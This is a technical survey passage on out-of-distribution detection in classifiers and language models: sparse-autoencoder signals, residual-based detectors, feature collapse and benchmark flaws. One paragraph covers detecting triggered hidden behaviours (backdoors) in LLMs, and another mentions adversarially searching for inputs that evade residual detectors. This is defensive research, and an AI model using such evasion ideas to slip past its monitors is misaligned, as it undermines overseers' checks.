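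One of the detectors counted the SAE directions that were active on a test question but never on the training questions. On Llama it averaged 73.7%, compared with 74.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. In this test, the SAE added almost no information beyond the simpler distance.

A different approach replaces the SAE with a second language model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for behaviour that has been trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. They fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of ordinary texts, then score each new prompt by the residual, the difference that remains between the two models' activations. The public model learns the ordinary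 behaviour but not the hidden one, so prompts that contain the trigger, or resemble it in meaning, leave a large residual. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the method reliably exposed hidden behaviour in both their own models and those of others. In principle, a harmless prompt that is very different from the ordinary texts could also leave a large residual, because the public model was not trained to match the suspect model on such prompts.

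An unusually large number of active directions may also have causes other than unfamiliar input. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) detect false statements without an SAE by counting how many directions in a text's activations are nearly as strong as the strongest one. They suggest that a model processing a false statement may represent both the statement and evidence against it, which spreads the activations over more directions. If so, a familiar falsehood could be mistaken for unfamiliar text, but their count may not behave like the number of active directions in an SAE.

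### New to the model or new to the autoencoder

An SAE has its own training set, so a large error may mean only that the text is new to the SAE. In the small-model experiment by Suresh and colleagues, the SAE and the language model were trained on the same stories. Typos were new to both, so the experiment can't show whether the score reflected what was new to the SAE or what was new to the language model. The company Goodfire trained the SAE for Llama on a million chat conversations, while Llama itself was trained on a far wider range of text. Stories full of typos could be new to the SAE, Llama, both or neither.

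Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) show in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* how much an SAE's reconstruction error depends on its training. They trained an SAE on activations from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B as it processed educational web pages. The SAE reproduced 71.9% of the variation in the activations on general text but only 45.5% on Russian text. They then trained a small second SAE, with 1,024 directions, to predict the first one's errors on Russian. Together the two reproduced 72.5% of the variation on Russian text, slightly more than the first alone had reproduced on general text. The second SAE removed the extra error without any change to Qwen, so the Russian texts were still exactly as familiar to Qwen as before.

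The two warning signs also conflicted in this study. On chemistry texts, the first SAE reproduced only 57.1% of the variation, but it used an average of 47 active directions, fewer than the 50 it used on general text. A detector would therefore have flagged the chemistry texts if it relied on error, but not if it relied on the number of active directions.

Requiring both signs would not solve the problem either. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes SAEs trained for Llama 3.1 8B on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Near the end of 8,192-token texts, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active directions rose from 50 to 55. Llama 3.1 can handle much longer texts, so the likely cause is that the SAEs were trained on short sequences. But nearly all the SAEs worked about as well as before on conversations with the chat version of the model.

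In other cases both explanations fit. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that SAEs for Gemma 2 did worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, and suggests that this is because they were trained on mostly English text. But the previous Gemma model was trained on that same text. If Gemma 2 also learned mostly from English, the records may have been less familiar to both the model and the SAEs.

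One remedy is to make the two training sets more similar. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training an SAE on text generated by the language model, so that the training data doesn't exceed the model's abilities. The aim was to learn more consistent directions, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. For detection, the generated text would also have to cover the rarer material the model has learned, or the SAE would treat that material as unfamiliar.

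The small story model makes a direct test possible. One could train two language models, one on clean stories and one on a mixture of clean stories and stories with typos, and then train two SAEs on each model's activations, one with clean text and one with the mixture. This gives four combinations:

| | SAE trained on clean stories | SAE trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on clean stories | Typos new to both | Typos new to the language model only |
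| Language model trained on the mixture | Typos new to the SAE only | Typos new to neither |

Raw scores from different models are not comparable, so for each combination one would measure the gap between the scores of the same stories with and without typos. The gap should be large only in the top row if the score measures what is new to the language model, and only in the left column if it measures what is new to the SAE. Suresh and colleagues tested only the top left combination. The result of Koriagin and colleagues suggests that the gap would be smaller in the right column than in the left, at least for the reconstruction error.

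The bottom left combination matters most in practice, because a large language model is usually trained on far more kinds of text than its SAE. The size of the error is hard to predict in this case. A language model that has learned to handle typos may give "hte" almost the same activations as "the" by its middle layers, and an SAE could then reconstruct those activations even if its training data contained no typos. If so, a large error would be reasonable evidence that a text is new to the language model, even when the SAE was trained on narrower data.

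## Which confident mistakes the residual catches and which it misses

The case for using the principal residual to find confident mistakes rests on three premises:

1. The features of familiar inputs stay close to a low-dimensional subspace.
2. The features of unfamiliar inputs leave that subspace.
3. How far they leave it is largely independent of the classifier's confidence.

If all three premises hold, a large residual exposes unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. The first premise holds fairly well, but the other two fail often enough that the residual misses many of these inputs.

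### Testing the premises

Wang and colleagues take the first premise as a common assumption, and the ResNet-18 in which 29 directions held 99.5% of the variation fits it. But networks differ in how concentrated their features are. One measure is the participation ratio

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

where the λᵢ are the variances of the training features along their principal directions. It is 4 if four directions share the variation equally and close to 1 if a single direction holds nearly all of it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, computed it for seven ImageNet networks and found that the variation is spread over more directions in transformers than in the most concentrated convolutional networks. A subspace of a given size tends to leave out more of the familiar variation in such networks, which makes a large residual less remarkable.

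The second premise is much weaker. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained five copies of ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes. They measured how well the residual alone separates nine kinds of unfamiliar image from familiar images that the network classifies correctly. Its AUROC was 91.3% for random noise and 82.8% for textures. For four of the nine it was below 50%, which means the unfamiliar images tended to have shorter residuals than the familiar ones. These four were similar classes from the rest of ImageNet (44.3%), everyday objects (47.8%), plants and animals (40.1%) and frames from colonoscopy videos (38.1%). Even inputs that look very different from ImageNet photographs, such as colonoscopy frames, can therefore lie near the subspace.

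Wang and colleagues' residual did much better on plants and animals with another network, scoring 76.8%. Training may explain part of such differences. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Many detectors did worse when the training departed from the standard recipe, though methods that use richer internal representations were less affected.

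On the third premise, Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 between CORE's energy and residual scores, although it varied more widely between individual networks. Even a correlation of zero across familiar images would not be enough to support the argument, which depends on residuals being large for the unfamiliar inputs that receive high confidence. An average over other images provides little evidence about those inputs.

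Li, Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether combining the two kinds of evidence helps, by adding a standardised Mahalanobis distance to a standardised confidence score. The sum outperformed either score alone for some networks on textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes. The network computes its logits from the same features that the distance uses, so neither score can detect an unfamiliar input that has the features of a familiar one.

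The table gives an example of each combination of confidence and residual for a classifier of everyday photographs.

| | Small residual | Large residual |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | An unfamiliar breed of dog that the network takes for a known one. Both signals miss it. | A close-up of a striped surface with a confident but wrong label. Only the residual catches it. |
| Low confidence | A familiar photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. Only confidence raises an alarm, and the alarm is false. | Random coloured noise. Both signals catch it. |

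Confidence alone can miss the striped surface. Li, Lu and colleagues found that logit-based scores did no better than guessing on the striped images in the textures collection, because the classifiers were as certain about these images as about familiar photographs. The unfamiliar breed is harder to detect because it shares the top left cell with most familiar photographs. A detector that uses only confidence and the residual cannot flag the breed without flagging those photographs too.

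### Certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers with ReLU units become more certain as inputs move away from their training data.

While the same units stay on and the same units stay off, such a network computes a linear function plus a constant. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Now take an input u and scale it up to tu, with t growing without limit. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are

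l(tu) = t·Vu + a

where the matrix V and the vector a no longer change. The gap between two logits grows in proportion to t unless Vu has the same value for both. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

Suppose the two logits in the final region are 2t and t + 3. At t = 1 they are 2 and 4, and the network predicts the second class with 88% confidence. At t = 10 they are 20 and 13, and it predicts the first with 99.9% confidence, even though the input has not become more like the first class. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region's V has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that t must be larger to reach the same confidence.

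The result depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the logits approach zero and the confidence approaches 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It does not cover transformers either, because attention is not piecewise linear.

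Does the residual help where confidence fails this badly? In a ReLU network, the feature vector also grows in a straight line once the input is far enough away, so we can write it as x = t·v plus a constant that soon becomes negligible. ViM ranks inputs by the scaled residual, α‖Rᵀx‖, plus the energy. The first term becomes t·α‖Rᵀv‖. If m is the largest logit that v produces, leaving out constants, the energy lies between −t·m − log C and −t·m. For large t, the score is therefore approximately

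t(α‖Rᵀv‖ − m)

If α‖Rᵀv‖ is larger than m, the score rises without limit and ViM raises an alarm. If it is smaller, the score falls without limit, and the input looks more familiar the farther it moves away. Because α is the average top logit divided by the average residual on the training data, ViM raises an alarm only if the ratio of residual to top logit is higher for v than for those two averages.

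In the earlier four-feature example, α was 8 and the average training residual was 0.5. For v = (1, 0, 0, 0.1), the residual at t = 100 is 10, twenty times the training average, but ViM's score is 80 − 100 = −20, lower than for any input in that example. For v = (1, 0, 0, 0.2), the score at t = 100 is 160 − 100 = 60, so ViM detects the input. The residual alone would flag both. NECO's ratio approaches a constant as t grows, so greater distance neither helps nor harms detection.

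### Unfamiliar inputs inside the subspace

Near-OOD inputs cause most of the misses in practice. Shin and Kim tested ViM on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the familiar data and measured an AUROC of 92.9% on far-OOD images but 77.0% on near-OOD ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on unfamiliar images taken from ImageNet's own validation set. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of supervised classifier and detector also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

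Shin and Kim trace the problem to the directions typical of each class. A far-OOD input mostly fails to activate the typical directions of its predicted class, while a near-OOD input activates them about as strongly as a genuine member does. The near-OOD input's features therefore stay in the region that familiar inputs occupy, and a score that measures departure from this region detects little.

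Their method, PLUS, looks for smaller differences inside that region. It scales the features to length 1 and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. For each class c, it picks the 16 dictionary directions that are most active on average and turns them into 16 perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Q_c. It then records the mean m_c and covariance Σ_c of the class's training features along these directions. For a new input with predicted class c, the signal is

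z(x) = (Q_cᵀx − m_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (Q_cᵀx − m_c)

which is a squared Mahalanobis distance within the 16 directions. PLUS ignores everything outside them, so it covers roughly what a residual leaves out. Finally, it standardises z and adds half of it to the standardised score of any existing detector.

The table gives AUROC on ViT-B/16 for five of the 18 detectors that Shin and Kim combined with PLUS.

| Detector | Near-OOD alone | Near-OOD with PLUS | Far-OOD alone | Far-OOD with PLUS |
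|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.4% | 73.3% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.5% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| ViM | 77.0% | 79.9% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.0% | 81.5% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 79.9% | 81.1% | 93.3% | 92.3% |

Adding PLUS improved near-OOD detection for all 18 detectors on all seven networks, 126 combinations in total. Such consistency is unusual in this field, but the largest gains went to weak detectors, which almost any good second score would improve. Shin and Kim tested whether adding other strong detectors would help as much. On ViT-B/16, the average near-OOD gain was 6.5 points with PLUS and 3.9 points with an existing detector, so PLUS does contribute something new. However, adding PLUS only lowered ViM's FPR95 on near-OOD images from 73.6% to 68.0%, so ViM still accepted about two thirds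 of them.

The choice of directions matters more than the use of a sparse autoencoder. When Shin and Kim replaced the 16 class directions with random ones, adding the signal to the normalised Mahalanobis distance gave no improvement. Ordinary PCA on each class's features did slightly better than the autoencoder on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and about 1.5 points worse on ResNet-50.

PLUS is weakest on textures, where the residual is strongest. On the same two transformers, z alone detected textures with an AUROC of 74% to 78%, compared with about 89% for iNaturalist. Texture images are close-ups of surfaces with no object in them, and Shin and Kim found that such images deviate little within the predicted class's directions.

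### Feature collapse and deliberate evasion

PLUS works only if the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ, and a network may not preserve any difference. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

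In the extreme case, called feature collapse, the network maps different inputs to the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary network trained to separate the clusters squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters was mapped onto one of them. A score computed from those features cannot distinguish that point from familiar ones. This is worse than losing information in the final layer's null space, because a detector can still recover that information from the features.

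A possible remedy is to make the network preserve distances, at least approximately. If inputs u₁ and u₂ have features x₁ and x₂, the requirement is

K_L · d(u₁, u₂) ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ K_U · d(u₁, u₂)

for some positive constants K_L and K_U. As *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains, this bi-Lipschitz constraint encourages both sensitivity and smoothness. The lower bound prevents different inputs from getting identical features, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

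Van Amersfoort and colleagues enforce the constraint with skip connections, which add a layer's input u to its output g(u). If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, with L below 1, then for two inputs a distance d apart, the sums u + g(u) are at least (1 − L)d apart. Spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances.

The experiments used two classifiers whose uncertainty should grow with distance from the training features. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the constraint raised AUROC from 49.8% to 95.9% for one classifier and from 87.6% to 95.8% for the other. However, the constrained and unconstrained versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

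*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that collapse still occurred when the training loss included a term for reconstructing the input from the features. Some features that the classes did not need disappeared completely. The bi-Lipschitz constraint did reduce collapse, mostly because of the skip connections. But it preserves distances between raw inputs, which van Amersfoort and colleagues admit are not very meaningful for images, and it does not guarantee that the features of an unfamiliar image will lie outside the principal subspace.

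Gupta and Adami changed an input step by step to raise a classifier's confidence, and in principle a similar search could also aim for a small residual, to find inputs that the detector misses. A small residual doesn't prove that an input is familiar, because the principal subspace contains many feature vectors that no familiar input produces.

Results on ordinary test images are weak evidence of how a detector will handle a deliberate search for inputs that fool it. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be uncertain about noise images, but still found confident predictions when they searched near those images. They then changed the training to lower confidence at the point near each noise image where it was highest. A residual detector would need the same kind of test before anyone relied on it against an adversary.

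### Large residuals on inputs that the classifier gets right

The residual can also make the opposite error and flag a correct answer. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, for example, the new images may have an unusual texture that produces a large residual, even though the classifier still recognises every fracture. The residual indicates that something has changed, but not whether the change affects the answer.

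Whether a detector should flag an image of a known class with added noise depends on the detector's purpose. Peng and colleagues counted such flags as successes, but an engineer who wants the classifier to cope with noise would count them as mistakes if the classifier still labeled the images correctly. Xia and Bouganis avoid the issue by defining out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as those whose true class is not among the known ones, so the classifier cannot label them correctly.

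Li, Lu and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a classifier that copes with mild changes than one that flags them, and that the two aims can conflict. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one also trained to be uncertain about a set of unrelated images, a method called outlier exposure. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy was more than 10% lower on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

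### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues attribute the misses to scores that measure the wrong thing. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features are from the training features, while a logit-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. They argue that no adjustment will turn either score into the probability that the input came from a different source.

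A linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features served as an "oracle", an estimate of the most the features could reveal. It could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of 100%.

Irrelevant directions caused further errors. When the researchers used unfamiliar examples to choose a small set of principal directions for the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped with one OOD data set made detection worse on others. ViM's subspace comes from familiar data alone, which cannot be used to identify the directions that will matter.

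A one-dimensional example from the paper shows that a better description of familiar data may not improve detection, because the best ranking depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a variance of 1. A detector that knows the familiar distribution exactly and flags low densities ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. If we move the model's mean far to the left, the model describes the familiar data very poorly, but the detector now ranks inputs from left to right, with those farthest right as the most unfamiliar, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%.

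There are good objections to parts of this argument. The oracle learned from examples of the same OOD source it had to detect, so a detector without such examples will usually do worse, even if its designers asked the right question. Much of the gap therefore reflects the value of knowing the source in advance. The oracle was also linear, and a nonlinear one might find differences it missed, so its remaining error is not necessarily a limit on every feature-based method. PLUS improved 18 detectors without any unfamiliar examples, so methods based only on familiar data still had room to improve.

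Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, for a detector on scanned documents. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC was 91.1%.

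This fault does not explain detectors' failures in general, however. Balachandran looked for it in 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data sets. Only one pair showed possible signs of it, which Balachandran attributes to the pair's difficulty. In 19 settings without the fault, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds could tell them apart from the model's responses with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector that used only familiar data matched it.

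Li, Lu and colleagues are right that a residual cannot guarantee detection, because nothing in a classifier's training forces unfamiliar inputs to have one. But a residual can still be a useful indirect signal. ViM's 92.9% on far-OOD images is evidence of this, though the signal is much weaker on near-OOD images, where ViM scores 77.0%.

### Deciding when to trust the answer

Someone who uses a classifier often cares less about where an input came from than about whether to accept the prediction. In selective classification, a system may withhold its answer. When some inputs are OOD, it should accept familiar inputs that it classifies correctly and reject both OOD inputs and familiar ones that it gets wrong. Xia and Bouganis measure success by the average cost of the accepted predictions:

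risk = [β × (wrong familiar predictions) + (1 − β) × (OOD inputs)] / (all accepted inputs)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how serious the two kinds of error are relative to each other. If a system accepts 90 correct predictions, 6 wrong ones and 4 OOD inputs, and β is 0.5, the risk is (3 + 2)/100 = 0.05.

The residual does not help detect mistakes on familiar images. In the ResNet-50 networks, it separated wrong from right predictions on these images with an AUROC of 47.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 90.4% for confidence. ViM, which combines the residual with energy, reached 80.6%. When the network mistakes a husky for a wolf in a familiar kind of photograph, the image still has familiar features, so there is no reason for the residual to be large.

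Detecting OOD inputs can conflict with catching the network's mistakes. An OOD detector can improve its results by scoring difficult familiar images as more familiar, because flagging them counts as a false alarm. But the network often gets those images wrong. Xia and Bouganis found that energy's advantage over confidence came mainly from this effect, not from better separation of OOD inputs from correct predictions.

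Their own method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), starts with confidence and lets the residual matter only when it is unusually large. Let p be the confidence, r the length of the residual, and r̄ and σ the mean and standard deviation of r on familiar data. With their default settings, and with higher meaning more suspicious, the score is

s_SIRC = (1 − p) · [1 + exp((r − r̄)/σ − 3)]

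The bracket is 1.05 for an average residual, so the score is close to 1 − p. The bracket rises to 2 for a residual three standard deviations above average and to about 21 for one six above. A prediction with 98% confidence and a residual six standard deviations above average scores 0.42, the same as a prediction with 60% confidence and an average residual.

The table gives results for ResNet-50, with OOD figures averaged over the nine data sets. The thresholds accept 95% of the correct familiar predictions, so lower figures are better. Two rows replace 1 − p with the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when several classes are about equally likely.

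| Score | Wrong familiar predictions accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Residual | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, confidence and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Using SIRC to add the residual to entropy cut the share of accepted OOD inputs by about eight points without worsening the detection of mistakes on familiar inputs. More than four fifths of that gain came from random noise and textures. On ImageNet classes similar to the familiar ones, the share stayed at about 59%, so SIRC does not fix near-OOD failure. It does limit the harm when the residual is misleading. On colonoscopy frames, ViM accepted 44.6% of the images and energy only 14.2%, whereas adding the residual through SIRC raised the share accepted by less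 than one point.

SIRC has a limit similar to ViM's far from the training data. Suppose the features are t·v, and the direction v produces a gap g between the top two logits. As t grows, 1 − p shrinks roughly as exp(−tg) and the bracket grows as exp(t‖Rᵀv‖/σ). The score therefore rises only if ‖Rᵀv‖/σ is larger than g. Otherwise, the growth of the bracket doesn't outweigh the fall in 1 − p, and the input passes.

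The best score also depends on which inputs the system will encounter. In evaluating SIRC, Xia and Bouganis measured the risk on mixtures of familiar and OOD inputs. Plain confidence did best when mistakes on familiar inputs dominated the risk, and SIRC with entropy and the residual improved on it most consistently as OOD inputs became more important. Li, Sha and colleagues object that the evaluation treats familiar and OOD inputs separately, which is true of the results in the table but not of the measurements on mixtures.

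Later work derives the ideal rule for rejecting inputs. *SCOD* (2024) proves that this rule depends on two quantities: the classifier's expected loss if the input is familiar, and the ratio of the input's probability under the OOD source to its probability under the familiar one. The rule rejects an input when a weighted sum of the two is too high. SIRC does not have this form, and the paper shows that it is suboptimal. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also derives an ideal rule and approximates it by combining two scores. One version uses only familiar data, and another uses a sample of OOD data.

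*SCOD* also proves that no method can reliably learn the ideal rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the OOD source. This supports the main point of Li, Lu and colleagues. A residual detector contributes one such assumption, that unfamiliar inputs leave the subspace. The paper's solution is to learn from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD inputs. A system already in use could collect this mixture from the inputs it receives, without anyone guessing in advance what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

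## How detectors are tested on novel and shifted data

In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on one data set, then compute detector scores for held-out images from that set (ID) and images from other data sets (OOD). They report how well the scores separate the two groups, usually as AUROC and FPR95. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and use 9,000 of its test photographs as ID inputs. Their near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show objects from other classes, and their far-OOD sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

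The result is meaningful only if the two groups of images differ in the intended way. If the OOD images include known classes, the test counts correct decisions as errors, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes. A detector can also succeed by picking up traces of image processing, so they left out two older sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, whose images contain obvious artefacts.

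Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the number of principal directions. Some earlier researchers chose these settings using the same OOD images on which they reported results, which makes a detector look better than it would on new data. Zhang and colleagues tune on separate OOD images, but their tuning images for ImageNet come from the same collection as one of the test sets, so that set is not a completely independent test. The first version of their benchmark had a worse fault, because the OOD images that some methods train on included some of the test classes. Part of the test therefore measured ordinary supervised learning.

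A fair test also needs several networks and several training runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network three times, the near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 for ViM. A lead of one or two points in a single run may be due to chance.

### Known objects in supposedly unfamiliar images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet by eye and counted those that showed an object from any of the 1,000 known classes, even in the background. The last column of the table gives the FPR95 a perfect detector would get by flagging every truly unfamiliar image and accepting 95% of the others.

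| OOD data set | Images with a known object | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases the picture happens to contain a known object, as when an image labelled "striped" in the textures collection shows a zebra.

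Known objects in supposedly unfamiliar test images can make a better classifier look worse. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole with high confidence, which counted as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects from Species, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the confidence score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the faulty images had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

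Contamination can also make a detector look better than it is. Before testing ViM, Wang and colleagues removed four texture classes that overlap with ImageNet, such as "bubbly", but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20% of the remaining images. With the BiT network, ViM accepted only 4.7% of the texture images. Even if every accepted image contained a known object, ViM must have flagged more than three quarters of the images with known objects as unfamiliar, and each of these counted as a success. ViM's excellent result on textures comes partly from flagging unusual close-ups, whether or not they show a known class.

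Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O to avoid some of these problems. They started from 125,436 photographs gathered from Flickr without a list of search terms, so the mix of subjects is fairly natural. For each photograph, a classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet classes, and at least two people independently judged whether the photograph belonged to any of them. The data set consists of the 17,632 images they agreed were OOD. The judges could still miss an object from an ImageNet class that wasn't among the ten proposed, which may explain some of the remaining 4.9%.

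Wang and colleagues also wanted a varied data set, because a narrow one is easier to "hack" with a method that happens to suit it. They compared the best of nine detectors with the average of all nine. The gap in AUROC was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 10.5 on textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O favours detectors that don't rely on confidence, because its creators selected images on which a ResNet-50 was wrongly confident.

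Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting every image themselves and keeping 5,879 images in 64 classes. They left out doubtful cases such as the Sumatran orangutan, which ImageNet's orangutan class could include. Sorting the images by class also reveals failures that an average hides. With a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

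They added 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white pictures, which a camera might produce if it broke or something covered the lens. ViM failed several of these sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while the confidence score flagged them all. These failures are surprising because ViM does so well on textures, and a test of photographs alone would have missed them.

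NINCO's images still come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might pick up differences in style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* avoids this by using mistakes in ImageNet, which went through the same collection process as the familiar images. Earlier annotators had found 2,597 validation images that they could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Three annotators re-examined these using image searches and AI-generated descriptions, and confirmed 655 as OOD.

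The benchmark paper tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong transformer. The best detector for each data set had an FPR95 of 5.8% on OpenImage-O, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. The lack of a difference in style may explain part of this gap, but the new set's images are also unusually difficult, since people had already mistaken each of them for a known class.

A detector's benchmark score also depends on how it treats misclassified ID images. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that modern detectors scored higher on earlier benchmarks by flagging fewer of these images, as Xia and Bouganis found with the energy score, rather than by detecting new classes better.

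### Known classes in a new style

Standard tests use in-distribution (ID) images from the same source as the training data, but a network in use will also receive images of known objects in fog, in drawings or under new lighting. Full-spectrum tests add such images to the ID test set. A detector should accept a blurred or painted dog and still flag an animal of an unknown class.

Zhang and colleagues add three sets of ID images to their ImageNet test. The first contains 10,000 photographs, each with one of 15 types of damage, such as blur or noise, at one of five levels of severity. The second shows known classes in other styles, and the third contains newly collected photographs. The OOD sets stay the same, so any fall in the scores comes from the new ID images.

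Zhang and colleagues report that full-spectrum tests are a significant challenge for all the methods they evaluated, including ViM. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports full-spectrum tests of methods that modify features before scoring them. ASH, which sets small features to zero, did best, and the others performed about the same as one another.

Residual methods face a particular difficulty here because they also react to changes of style. Di Salvo and colleagues tested detectors on microscope images of tissue with three kinds of change, and their results give some idea of how strong this reaction is. The table shows the AUROC for separating the changed images from familiar ones.

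| Detector score | New imaging device | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 45.8% | 47.0% | 76.3% |
| Autoencoder residual, plain length | 86.5% | 77.8% | 99.9% |
| PCA residual, plain length | 92.1% | 82.9% | 100.0% |
| MaRS | 93.4% | 83.4% | 100.0% |

The near-OOD images came from other types of cancer and other species, and the far-OOD images came from unrelated medical uses. All three pure residual scores reacted more strongly to a new device than to a near-OOD change. Di Salvo and colleagues counted images from the new device as OOD, so this behaviour improved the detectors' measured performance. A full-spectrum test would instead count those images as ID, and many would probably look more anomalous to the detectors than the near-OOD images.

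Researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag covariate shifts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that they should, because these shifts can make a network's answers unreliable. In *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, Averly (2023) makes the decision depend on the classifier, so a detector should accept a foggy photograph of a dog if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. This seems closest to what most users need, but retraining the network can change which images the detector should accept, so testers have to make a new list for each network.

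Better training can help with both goals. Zhang and colleagues found that several ways of altering training images, designed to make classifiers more robust, also improved detection in standard and full-spectrum tests. One of these, AugMix, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2% in the standard test.

### Rankings that change with the network and the data

A detector's rank depends heavily on the OOD data. The table compares ViM with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in the standard tests of Zhang and colleagues. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

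| ID data | MSP, near-OOD | ViM, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | ViM, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 72.1% | 85.2% | 92.7% |

ViM has a higher AUROC than plain confidence on far-OOD data in every row, but a lower one on near-OOD data in three of the four. Testing only far-OOD sets would therefore usually lead to the opposite conclusion about ViM from testing only near-OOD sets.

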